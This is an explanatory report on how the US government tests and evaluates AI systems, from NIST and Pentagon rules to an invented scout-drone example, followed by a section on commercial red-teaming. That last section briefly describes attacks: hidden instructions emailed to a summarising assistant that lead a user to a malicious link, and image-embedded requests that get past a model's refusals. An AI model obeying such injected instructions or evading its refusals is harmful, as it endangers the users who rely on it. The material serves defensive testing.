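# Test and evaluation of AI systems for government use, and how it differs from commercial red-teaming

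## What is test and evaluation, and what is it meant to assure?

Test and evaluation means collecting data on a system by testing it, then judging from the data whether the system meets a stated need. Governments do this before they rely on aircraft, missiles or payroll software, and they now have to do it for artificial intelligence (AI) too. They hope to gain assurance, which means justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system has a stated property, such as working when needed or withstanding an attack. The United States has the most developed public rules. Many of them come from the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, and current official documents use both names.

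### The terms

NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls the practice TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, as do recent presidential directives. The four terms describe overlapping activities, not successive steps. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, defines evaluation most broadly, as any documented judgment of whether, or how far, a system meets a set of criteria. Testing is one way to get evidence for that judgment, by measuring some characteristic with a fixed, repeatable procedure. Interviews with users can also provide evidence, but they are not tests in this strict sense. Verification is an evaluation of a system against the specification its builders worked to, and validation is an evaluation against its owner's intended use.

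Suppose a forestry agency buys a model to detect smoke in camera feeds, under a contract that requires it to catch at least 95 percent of visible plumes in daylight. Engineers test the model on 2,000 daytime images of smoke, and it flags 1,940 of them, or 97 percent. This result verifies that the model meets its specification. The agency then tries the model with the dispatchers who will use it. The model also raises an alarm at every bank of morning fog, so the dispatchers learn to ignore it within a week, and fire crews learn of fires no sooner than before. The model has therefore failed validation. Evaluation is the overall judgment of these results, including what to do about a model that meets its contract but doesn't help the agency.

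The vendor in this story could have run the verification in its own offices, but not the validation, which NIST says requires knowing the use case, the context and the requirements of the organisation that will own the system. NIST also says this knowledge is split along the supply chain. A model's developer understands the model but is unlikely to know what resellers and end users will do with it, while the end user knows the job but lacks the developer's technical insight. The gap is widest for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which customers can use for many tasks the developer never specified.

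Pentagon documents use some of these words differently. In the glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the department's main policy on operational testing, "verification" and "validation" apply only to models and simulations. Validating a flight simulator, for example, means establishing how accurately it represents real flight for its intended use. NIST's "validation" is closer to the Pentagon's "operational testing."

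In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers or misusers to search for a system's failures. The results can provide evidence for an evaluation, though NIST warns that some common uses of the term in AI conflict with one another and with its use in other fields.

### Testing weapons before buying them

The government's approach to testing, including its wariness about who runs the tests, grew out of weapons buying. By the early 1980s Congress was hearing that the officials who acquired weapons had conflicts of interest when they also oversaw the field tests. The tests were inadequate, and the forces were receiving systems that performed poorly. Congress responded in 1983 by creating a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, according to *Test and Evaluation* (1997) by GAO, Congress's audit office. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1995), one of the senators who wrote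 the law spoke of "guns that do not shoot, bombs that do not explode" while defending the Director's office against an unsuccessful attempt to abolish it.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the President appoints the Director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent, and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. The Director can take views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, and is independent of every official responsible for acquisition. The same section defines operational test and evaluation as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. The Director may advise on developmental testing but cannot be given responsibility for it.

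The difference between those two kinds of testing is clearest in aviation. Developmental testing runs throughout a system's development, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF). It covers components, subsystems and the fit between hardware and software, and it checks technical performance against the contract. In operational testing, representative personnel use the system in conditions as close as possible to combat, and testers measure whether they can accomplish the mission with it. The Air Force has traditionally kept the two separate. An aircraft that failed developmental testing went back to the engineers, and one that passed moved on to operational testing. If it failed there, it returned to developmental testing. It went to operational units only after passing both.

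The Javelin anti-tank missile shows what the second stage can add. The Army had made more than 50 design changes since the missile's operational test in 1993, and it held that passing technical tests was enough assurance. The operational test office disagreed and insisted on another operational test before full production, with soldiers carrying the missile a representative distance before firing it. GAO reports that missiles carried this way failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed wiring harness on an external restraining pin. The Army redesigned the part.

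GAO studied 13 weapon programmes, including the Javelin, and found that the office's oversight made testing more thorough and more realistic. It also found that the office typically pressed for more tests, while the services were willing to accept more risk. Service officials replied that the extra tests were unnecessary or beyond their resources. These cases can show that independent oversight catches faults, but hardly how many it misses. GAO also said that the office can reduce the risk of a weapon reaching full production without adequate tests, but cannot ensure that only proven weapons reach that stage or that a weapon will work once troops have it.

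Live-fire testing came a little later, under a law first enacted in 1986. The law now bars major vehicles and weapon platforms built to protect their users from going beyond low-rate production until testers have fired at them the munitions they are likely to meet in combat. The target must carry its usual fuel and other dangerous materials, and the first concern is what would happen to the people inside. Missiles and major munitions must likewise be tested against realistic targets. The Secretary of Defense can waive the requirement if testing would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must certify this to Congress and explain how the department will evaluate the system instead.

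Operational and live-fire testers give their findings in terms that DoD Instruction 5000.98 defines at some length:

- **Effectiveness** is the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions. The subject is the unit, so an accurate sensor that swamps its operators with alerts could still count as ineffective.
- **Suitability** is the degree to which forces can put a system into field use and keep it there. Reliability belongs here, along with availability, safety, maintenance, training and the interface between people and machine.
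- **Survivability** is the degree to which a system and its users can survive an attack and resume the mission. It includes how easily an enemy can hit the system, how badly a hit damages it and how well it recovers.

Weapons are also evaluated for lethality. The instruction now counts cyberattack among the threats that live-fire testing covers, so for software, survivability includes much of what an engineer would call security.

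### Why AI strains the tradition

Engineers specify what a conventional system should do and design each part to do it. An AI model acquires its behaviour from training data, and nobody writes down in advance what it will do with each input. Testers rely heavily on inferring how a system will behave in untested conditions from how it behaved in tests. If an aircraft handles well at two speeds, an engineer who understands the wing has good grounds for expecting it to handle well at most speeds in between. Testers have much weaker grounds for this kind of inference with a large model. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists among its challenges that black-box AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

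Complex systems are usually tested by checking each part and then how the parts fit together. NIST explains that this works badly for AI systems because a model's behaviour is hard to predict, which makes it hard to reason about its effect on everything built on top of it. The training data may also be unavailable or too extensive to review, and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models.

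Many language models choose each next word partly by chance, so the same question can get a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. A system that fails one time in twenty will pass a single trial 95 percent of the time. Testers therefore have to repeat trials and report a rate, and NIST tells them to expect probabilistic findings and to communicate them as such. Weapons testers are used to some of this, since missiles also miss by chance, but they have less practice with systems whose answers may also change when the user rephrases the request.

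Conditions of use are harder to test for. The National Academies say deployed models are certain to encounter conditions that their training data did not represent, and to behave in unanticipated ways when they do. Their example is a model that mislabels an object that was not in its training data, which is a nuisance in most settings but a catastrophe if the label is used in a targeting decision. Testers cannot try everything beforehand, because just twenty conditions that can each be present or absent (rain, glare, a new camera, a tired operator) make more than a million combinations. The conditions also include people, so a component that works well in an evaluation may do worse once an organisation starts using it in its own way.

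Finally, the system changes after purchase. Developers retrain models as conditions shift, and each retrained version needs testing on both the old and new conditions, because better performance on one can come with worse performance on the other. A test sequence that ends when the system reaches the field misses these later versions. The National Academies concluded that the clear split between developmental and operational testing, which had served the Air Force for 70 years, fails for AI and software. They also found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and keeping it up to date. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a briefing for the Pentagon's developmental test office, likewise urge the department to treat testing as a process that starts at the beginning of the system's life rather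 than as a single event.

"Fails" may be too strong, since updates, chance variation and surprising conditions all existed before AI. The Javelin changed more than 50 times between operational tests, and ordinary software changes constantly. DoD Instruction 5000.98 already expects software programmes to deliver new capabilities at least once a year, with operational testers watching the automated tests in the development pipeline. Since December 2024 there has also been a separate manual for AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). But when a system's behaviour is learned, engineers lose much of their basis for saying which old results still hold after a change, or how far a result applies beyond the cases tested. Testing with a typical user in realistic conditions is, if anything, more important for an AI system than for a missile, but one good trial with that user supports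 a narrower conclusion than it used to.

### What the tests are supposed to assure

Effectiveness, suitability and survivability apply to anything the Pentagon buys. For AI, US authorities have drawn up further lists of desirable properties. These lists differ, and three of the lists matter most.

The oldest is the Pentagon's set of ethical principles. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) lists them in full: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Testing is mentioned only under "reliable", which requires that AI capabilities have "explicit, well-defined uses" and that their safety, security and effectiveness be tested within those uses throughout their life cycles. That wording fits a model that finds vehicles in aerial photographs better than it fits a chatbot, whose uses are neither explicit nor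 well defined. "Traceable" means that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods and data sources are open to audit. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The principles still have official standing. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* described them as the basis of the department's approach to "Responsible AI". GAO also recorded a change of emphasis in a strategy that the Secretary of Defense issued in January 2026, which put speed of adoption first and stated that Responsible AI should use models free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

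The second list comes from NIST's risk management framework, which is meant for organisations of every kind and is now under revision. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: it should be valid and reliable, safe, fair (with harmful bias managed), protective of privacy, explainable and interpretable, secure and resilient, and accountable and transparent. Validity and reliability are the basis for the others. NIST describes a secure system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. It uses explainability to mean the mechanisms by which a system works ("how" it reached a decision) and interpretability to mean the meaning of the system's output given its purpose ("why" it reached that decision). NIST also warns that the characteristics can conflict, so an organisation may have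 to give up some predictive accuracy to get a model that people can interpret.

The newest list has the most direct force for military and intelligence agencies, because it comes from the President. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires those agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines each term:

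- **Reliability** is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- **Robustness** is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions.
- **Steerability** is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action.

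The first definition is nearly the same as the international one that NIST uses, but the memorandum leaves out the words "for a given time interval." The omission matters to a tester because a system that runs for an hour without failure is not as reliable as one that runs for a month. The memorandum does state explicitly that robustness includes performance outside the intended conditions.

The three lists treat security, reliability and explainability quite differently:

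| | Pentagon principles (2020) | NIST framework (2023) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | A principle of its own, which also takes in safety, security and effectiveness | Half of "valid and reliable", the base for the rest | One of the four properties |
| Security | Inside "reliable" | "Secure and resilient" | Outside the four, with its own definition |
| Explainability | Not named; "traceable" comes closest | "Explainable and interpretable" | Not named |

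NSPM-11 gives security substantial attention, although it is not one of the four. The White House defines "AI security" separately, as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems from design through deployment, and this protection must extend from chips and data centres to models and applications. The sentence in the memorandum that orders testing contains a second list, of what TEVV and other measures are to assure: confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. Only reliability is on both lists. Agencies must also assure steerability and controllability, but that sentence does not tie them to any test. How testers will handle them depends partly on the standard TEVV methods that the memorandum orders agencies to draw up.

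The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, views the standard more favorably. Its *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls it "precise" and explains the last two properties as being steerable to the commander's intent and controllable when the system drifts. The definitions are clearer than most, but they contain no thresholds, and the phrases "as required" and "under given conditions" leave the hard choices to whoever writes the requirement for a particular system.

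Explainability appears nowhere in NSPM-11. It is not one of the four properties, it is not in the definitions, and the passage on research priorities only repeats the four. Controllability does not require it, since an operator can monitor a system and shut it down without knowing why it acted as it did. Steerability concerns a system's internal behaviour, but shaping that behaviour is different from explaining it. Agencies can still ask vendors for explanations, but a Pentagon tester who wanted to mark a system down for opacity would have to argue from the "traceable" principle of 2020 or show that the opacity interfered with one of the four properties.

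## How does the US military test an AI-enabled system, step by step?

Suppose an Army brigade wants a small unarmed drone to help its scouts find vehicles. A model on board draws a box around anything in the camera feed that it identifies as a vehicle, and a soldier at a ground station checks the boxes and reports the real vehicles by radio. The drone and all figures given for it below are invented. The steps come from the Pentagon's published rules and guidance, chiefly the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 of December 2024, which governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer, so it suits a vehicle detector trained on labelled pictures. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward)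 until test procedures for them mature.

### Binding rules and advice

The manual is binding, and a programme on the operational test office's oversight list needs the Director's approval to depart from it. The Pentagon does not appear to have revised it, since the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of manuals, had entries as recent as July 10, 2026, and recorded no change to this one. A revision may be coming, because the White House ordered the department in NSPM-11 to bring its AI policies into line with the memorandum and then review them every year. Directive 3000.09, which sets policy on autonomy in weapons, is also binding, as is the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which prescribes procedures for cyber testing while a system is still in development.

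Testers also have guidance that they are not required to follow. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) is for government teams who test AI during development. It says little about older AI that follows rules written by people, which for a tester is "just software". The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) states that it "is not a directive".

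The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues the Pentagon's guidance on AI testing. Its framework divides the work into four categories: the model, systems integration, human-systems integration and operational testing. Manual 5000.101 covers these areas in roughly the same order. Programme managers must follow the manual's requirements but can choose whether to use the methods in the guidebooks.

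### From a need to a test strategy

The brigade's scouts take too long to find vehicles, and somebody has to turn that complaint into requirements. The formal process for doing so changed in January 2026, when the Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced the previous system, known as JCIDS, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Writing a requirement that someone can test is still difficult. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes requirements that are too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. A requirement such as "detects vehicles reliably in all weather" would have several of these faults.

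A better version of the drone requirement has three parts. The model should find at least 90 percent of the vehicles in view, by day and on clear nights. At least 80 percent of the boxes it draws should contain a vehicle. A scout team with the drone should report a column of vehicles within five minutes of the column entering the search area more often than a team without the drone. This last part is about the soldiers' job, so testing the model alone can't show whether it has been met.

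The Department of Defense's February guidebook adds most at this early point, because it recommends involving testers from the start of development. Developers train and refine a model many times, and if a tester discovers only at the end that the training pictures contain no snow, the fault is expensive to fix. The guidebook also recommends that testers help shape the concept of employment, which is the plan for how a unit will use the system. A false box wastes a few seconds if scouts use boxes only as hints about where to point the camera next, but it may kill somebody if artillery fires on it. The same error rate can therefore be acceptable under one plan and intolerable under another, so a requirement written without the plan is close to meaningless.

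The programme then writes a test strategy. Under the Department of Defense's manual, an assessment of the risks must inform how much testing the strategy calls for. The strategy must also cover the evaluation of people and machine working together, the use of simulation for rare and dangerous conditions, safety, the Pentagon's ethical principles, and a plan for monitoring the system once it is in service. Two short documents go with it:

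- A **data card** describes a dataset. The drone's card would state where the pictures came from, who labelled them, what the labellers did about a truck half hidden by a barn, and that nine in ten pictures date from summer.
- A **model card** describes a trained model: its intended uses, its limitations and its measured performance in relevant conditions. The drone's card might warn that nobody has tried the model over snow.

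The strategy must also specify metrics, such as the manual's examples of accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the model finds. Precision is the share of its boxes that contain a vehicle. Accuracy is the share of all its judgements that are correct, which can be badly misleading for this kind of task. If engineers divide each frame into small squares and 99 percent of the squares are empty ground, a detector that never finds anything is 99 percent accurate.

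The vendor can later refuse to hand over what testers need if the contract doesn't require it. Under the manual, test organisations therefore work with the programme manager on contract terms that give testers access to the training data, the model's architecture and trained parameters, and details of how the developer trained it.

### The four datasets

The manual divides the data into four sets, which differ in purpose and in who may see them. (It uses "validation" here in the machine-learning sense of tuning a model, which has little to do with validation as NIST defines it.)

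| Dataset | Purpose | Who sees it | For the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it; it may not serve to judge operational performance | Developer and testers | 40,000 labelled pictures from flights over US bases |
| Validation | The developer tracks learning and tunes settings with it | Developer and testers | 5,000 more from the same flights |
| Test | Both sides measure the finished model with it | Developer and testers | 5,000 pictures, some from later flights |
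| Independent test | Testers judge performance on cases the model has never met | Testers only | Footage of 1,000 vehicles that the Army's testers filmed elsewhere |

Sharing the ordinary test set lets the developer and tester calculate the same score, so they can discuss the model rather than dispute the data. It also lets the developer adjust the model, knowingly or not, until that score looks good. The independent set guards against this because it is kept secret from the developer. The Department of Defense's manual requires the programme manager and the test organisations to set up a "trusted agent" who helps to build and maintain the test data. The manual's terms are slightly inconsistent, since one passage has the ordinary test set shared with developers and a later one has testers withhold "the test datasets", but its glossary makes clear that the independent set is the secret one.

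No picture in the independent set may also appear in the other three. This rule isn't enough by itself, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different pictures of the same truck in the same light, and a model that learned from the first will have little trouble with the second. Careful testers therefore avoid splitting footage from one flight or site between the independent set and the others. The developer also learns a little about the hidden data each time the testers report a score and the developer retrains in response. Under the manual, the independent set grows over time, and the new footage helps with this problem as well as with coverage.

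The independent set must represent operations and mix cases like the training data with new kinds of case. It must also allow for faulty inputs, such as a frozen frame or mud on the lens. The set must be built around existing scenarios, such as those defence planners use. This gives testers something definite to film, but it ties the test to situations planners have already imagined. A model may handle all of them well and still fail under a distribution shift (a difference between its earlier data and the data it receives in use) that nobody planned for.

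### Testing the model, then the drone

Suppose the model draws 1,100 boxes on the independent footage, and 920 of them contain one of the 1,000 vehicles. Its recall is 92 percent and its precision is 84 percent, so it meets both requirements. The breakdown is less comfortable:

| Position of the vehicles | Number | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 700 | 679 | 97% |
| Under trees | 200 | 170 | 85% |
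| Under camouflage nets | 100 | 71 | 71% |

The overall figure depends on how many vehicles are in each setting. An enemy who knows that drones are overhead will hide vehicles. If 70 percent of them were under nets, 20 percent under trees and only 10 percent on the road, the same model would find about 76 percent and fail. The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to define what makes a test adequate. Its examples, which address this problem, include measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether combinations of features that occur in the field (a netted truck, at dusk, in rain) also occur in the test set.

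Testers also need to know exactly which model they tested. Training involves chance, so training twice on the same pictures can produce somewhat different models. A score of 92 percent applies only to the version tested, and testers have to score each new version separately.

Because no set of test pictures can cover everything, the Department of Defense's February guidebook recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods such as mathematical proof. For the drone, an engineer might prove that the flight software always turns for home when it loses its radio link. Proving that the model finds vehicles is harder, because nobody can define mathematically everything that counts as a vehicle in a picture. Formal methods will probably be more useful for checking the software around the model than the model itself.

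The manual treats tests of the model alone as optional, listing what they "may include". Tests of the model inside the complete system "must" cover a series of points, starting with how the model interacts with other components and with the people who use it. This makes sense for a weapons tester, since soldiers never use a model by itself.

Integration can change a model's performance even when no one retrains it. The drone's processor is small, so engineers compress the model to fit, and the manual specifically requires testers to consider the effects of compression. The compressed version finds 903 of the same 1,000 vehicles, which still meets the requirement but loses most of the margin before the drone has flown.

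Problems can also arise when each part works properly. For example, the autopilot might fly closer to any box in which the model has low confidence, to give the camera a better view. If the model had low confidence in a box around a sun-warmed boulder, the drone would descend. If confidence stayed low from the new angle, the drone could circle the boulder until the battery ran down. The manual calls such unexpected patterns "emergent behaviour", which testers must characterise along with the consequences of errors.

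Testers can do some of this search in simulation. The military distinguishes live tests (real people and equipment), virtual tests (real people in simulators) and constructive tests (simulated people and equipment), and the manual encourages testers to combine all three. A constructive test can run thousands of drone flights through fog overnight and crash simulated drones without destroying real ones. Its results are useful only if the simulated fog is realistic enough, so a simulation must pass formal verification, validation and accreditation before its results can count.

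### Adding the soldiers

Once the drone works technically, testers evaluate it with the people who will use it. At this stage, the Department of Defense's manual calls for evaluating usability, response time, the quality of the instructions, whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. It also calls for quantitative assessments of operators' mental and physical state. A simple way to test whether users recognise unexpected behaviour is to plant errors. In the drone's test, 12 soldiers watch recorded feeds for two hours each while testers insert 40 obvious mistakes, such as a box around a haystack or an unmarked tank in the open. The soldiers catch 34 of the 40.

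The six they missed matter more if the soldiers would have caught them without the model. A person who has learned to trust the boxes may stop looking at the rest of the screen, so a team with a good detector can miss a vehicle that someone watching plain video would have spotted. The Department of Defense's February guidebook lists "calibrated trust" among the things to test, meaning that people rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies. Soldiers can also trust a system too little, like the dispatchers who stopped listening to the smoke detector after a week of fog. To tell whether the drone helps, testers need to know how the same soldiers perform without it.

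In the operational test, the service's operational test agency makes that comparison in the field, with ordinary scouts instead of the contractor's engineers. Over ten days, teams with the detector and teams with plain drone video search for the same 50 vehicle columns. The teams with the detector report 41 in time, and the others report 33. That looks like a real improvement, although chance alone could occasionally produce a gap this large.

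Before such a test, the manual requires a plan that states how the test data relate to the training data, which data are real and which are synthetic, and how often the developer trains the model. The plan must also state whether any training happens during the test, because if the model changes partway through, the results before and after the change come from different versions. During the test, testers must document unexpected outcomes and develop a rationale for how the system performs across the full range of conditions, including those they did not try. Live-fire testers must attack the model and its data as well as the drone's body.

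The manual directs the agency to use as much outside data as possible in addition to its own trials, including the contractor's tests and simulations. This saves money and covers more conditions, but the contractor chooses its own tests, so the agency has to judge how much that choice makes the product look better than it is.

These steps do not happen strictly in order. If the operational test shows that the drone fails at dusk, the developer gathers dusk pictures and trains a new version, and much of the work starts again.

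### Drift and retesting

The brigade takes the drone to a new region in late autumn, where the leaves are falling, the light is changing and the local trucks have canvas roofs. The incoming pictures gradually become less like the ones the model learned from, which engineers call data drift. The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to make it possible to detect drift promptly and to support safeguards such as automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and the ability to go back to an earlier version.

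Detecting drift is hard because pictures from the field do not come with correct answers. A programme can track how bright the pictures are, how many boxes the model draws per hour and how often soldiers reject them. If rejections climb from 16 to 30 percent, the programme can see that precision has fallen. But a vehicle the model misses usually leaves no record, because the soldier has no box to reject. Recall can therefore fall for a long time without anyone noticing, which is more dangerous for scouts than a fall in precision. To catch this, the programme could have analysts label a random sample of stored footage every month, or park vehicles in known places and see whether the drone finds them.

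The manual leaves the trigger for a retest to the programme manager, who must write criteria for further operational testing, live-fire testing and reporting into the plan for maintaining the system. It identifies kinds of change that should matter, including model updates, drift, new sensors or data feeds, and new threats. Reasonable triggers for the drone would include any retrained model, a different camera, a move to terrain missing from the independent test set, and two weeks in which soldiers reject more than a quarter of the boxes.

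This flexibility is sensible because a new map font needs less testing than a new model. But the person who writes the retest triggers is also responsible for the programme's cost and schedule, and every retest adds expense and delay. The operational test office reviews test documents for programmes on its oversight list, which gives some protection against triggers that no change would ever meet, but smaller programmes have less protection.

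Any retest should include the old summer footage, because an update with 10,000 autumn pictures might raise recall among bare trees but lower it on summer roads.

### More autonomy, and weapons

The September 2025 guidebook does not cover the drone in its current form. The Department of Defense limited the guidebook to systems that act independently and physically in the world, and excluded "human decision aids that do not physically act". Its advice applies if the brigade lets the drone choose its own search route.

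When nobody is in continuous control, the software itself must observe, interpret, decide and act. The guidebook points out that this shifts responsibility for safety from the user towards the designer, developer and tester. Several of the methods it recommends are meant for software that testers cannot fully predict. One is runtime assurance, in which a simple, well-tested monitor watches the complicated software and takes over if it is about to cross a limit. For the drone, the monitor might enforce a minimum height and a no-fly zone. Testers then have to establish that the monitor works, which is much easier than establishing that the route planner will never plan an unsafe route.

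Another method is cognitive instrumentation, which records what the software perceived and decided so that testers can spot a correct turn made for the wrong reason. A further recommendation is task-based certification, under which the drone might qualify first to search a road in daylight and only later to search a village at night.

If the drone were armed, Directive 3000.09 would apply. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The *Defense Primer* also notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must go through rigorous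 verification and validation of their hardware and software, and through realistic developmental and operational tests.

Those tests have to show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. They also have to show that it completes an engagement within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, breaks off or requests operator input. The summary in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, also highlights the requirement that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

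The directive is stricter than the manual about later changes. After a weapon passes its operational test, any change to it requires a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to check that critical safety features still work. If the change lets the weapon enter a new operating state, that state needs further testing. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from a small group of senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

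The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply to the scouts' drone, even if artillery fires on what the drone finds. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The vehicle detector would then be part of a weapon. The argument has some force, because a model that determines which trucks a tired soldier looks at has a good deal of influence over which trucks get hit. But the change would also bring many maps, radios and databases under the directive, and a review meant for a few unusual weapons might become a formality for hundreds of ordinary systems.

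On June 5, 2026, the White House gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year afterwards. No public report of the update had appeared by the beginning of December, although the department could have issued it without publicity. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest one known to the public.

A week after the order, before there was any revised text, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary asking how the department would limit the risks if a revision compressed testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* gives a reason for such concern, reporting that an earlier Pentagon order had implied the department would reassess its previous restraints. The Senate's defence bill would put some of the directive's testing protocols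 into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, so an administration could not remove them by rewriting the directive. NOTUS also notes that the directive has no testing protocols specific to AI, so an update could add requirements as well as remove them.

### From results to a decision

By now the programme has results about different things, gathered in different conditions. It can organise them in an assurance case, which the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends. This is a structured argument that divides an overall claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each one. Honest authors also record what the evidence leaves in doubt. For the original drone, the overall claim could be that scouts who use it find vehicles sooner, by day and on clear nights, in the places where the brigade expects to fight.

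| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds at least 90% of vehicles | 920 of 1,000 on the independent set | Only 71 of 100 under nets |
| It still does so on the drone's processor | 903 of 1,000 after compression | Almost no margin; no flights in freezing weather |
| Soldiers catch its mistakes | 34 of 40 planted errors | Sessions lasted two hours, but real shifts last eight |
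| Teams with the drone do the job better | 41 of 50 columns reported in time, against 33 of 50 | The mock enemy made little effort to hide |
| The programme will notice if performance falls | Alerts when soldiers reject too many boxes | Missed vehicles leave no record |

The third column shows that the operational test, though the most realistic, doesn't fill the largest gap in the laboratory evidence. The model is weak on hidden vehicles, and the operational test included hardly any. Monitoring has the same gap, because its figures leave out any vehicle under a net that the model misses. A reader of five separate test reports, each with a passing grade, could easily overlook this.

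An assurance case can also leave out doubts about the system, because the people who write it usually want the system approved and the format does not require them to list doubts they dislike or have not thought of. A neat table can also make a weak argument look thorough. The Department of Defense's manual does not require an assurance case; its closest requirement is a rationale covering the full range of conditions.

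An official called the milestone decision authority, whose rank depends on the size of the programme, decides whether the programme moves to the next stage. Testers supply the evidence for that decision. Under the manual, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering also gives the official an independent analysis of the test data for many of the programmes whose developmental testing the Under Secretary oversees.

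Safety risks go through a separate approval process. Under long-standing Pentagon rules, a programme manager may accept low and medium risks, a programme executive officer may accept serious ones, and only the service's acquisition executive may accept high ones. For serious and high risks, a user representative must also agree. These rules suit safety hazards, such as a drone falling on a soldier, better than performance limits, such as a drone missing three in ten vehicles under nets. The manual does not name anyone who must sign for performance limits.

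The milestone decision authority might approve the drone for roads and open country, forbid its use over snow, and order a second operational test against an enemy that hides. The brigade commander would then have to remember that enemy troops may be in a wood even when the screen shows none.

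## How does commercial red-teaming work, and how does it differ from test and evaluation?

The Army could test the scouts' drone because somebody had written down what it was for. A company that releases a general-purpose model has much less guidance on what to test. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit supported by the large AI companies, explained in a letter to NIST that the inputs and possible harms of such a model are far harder to list in advance than those of a specialized one. A model that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, for example, takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, so its testers know fairly well what could go wrong.

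AI companies therefore rely heavily on red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures. The term comes from the military. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that by the 1960s the US armed forces were using "red team" for the side that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. Computer security specialists adopted the idea, and AI companies later did too.

### Inside a company's exercise

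Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team ran more than 80 operations covering over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Some were standalone models, and others were complete systems, such as assistants built into other software.

The red team starts from a harm and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. For example, a scammer could email hidden instructions to someone whose assistant summarises their messages, and the assistant could follow them and lead the user to click on a malicious link. People can also trigger failures without hostile intent. In some operations, testers played users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one and one who talked about self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond.

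A red team can't try every attack, so it rules some out. For example, a small model that can't read a particular encoding doesn't need testing against attacks written in it. The team also considers how the model will be used, because a model can do more damage summarising patient records than helping someone write a short story.

Simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. One model that accepts both pictures and text usually refused to help with illegal activity when testers typed the request, but often complied when the instructions were in a picture. Testers who looked only at the AI model in a video-processing product would have missed its weakness, an outdated piece of ordinary software that let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a doctored file.

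Microsoft also built PyRIT, a free tool that generates variations on an attack, runs them and scores the replies. It lets the team cover more ground and repeat an attack often enough to estimate how frequently it succeeds. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can score replies for hate speech but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, so they used human specialists for those subjects. Other scoring needs no specialist but still takes manual work. To look for gender bias in an image generator, testers wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving anyone's gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

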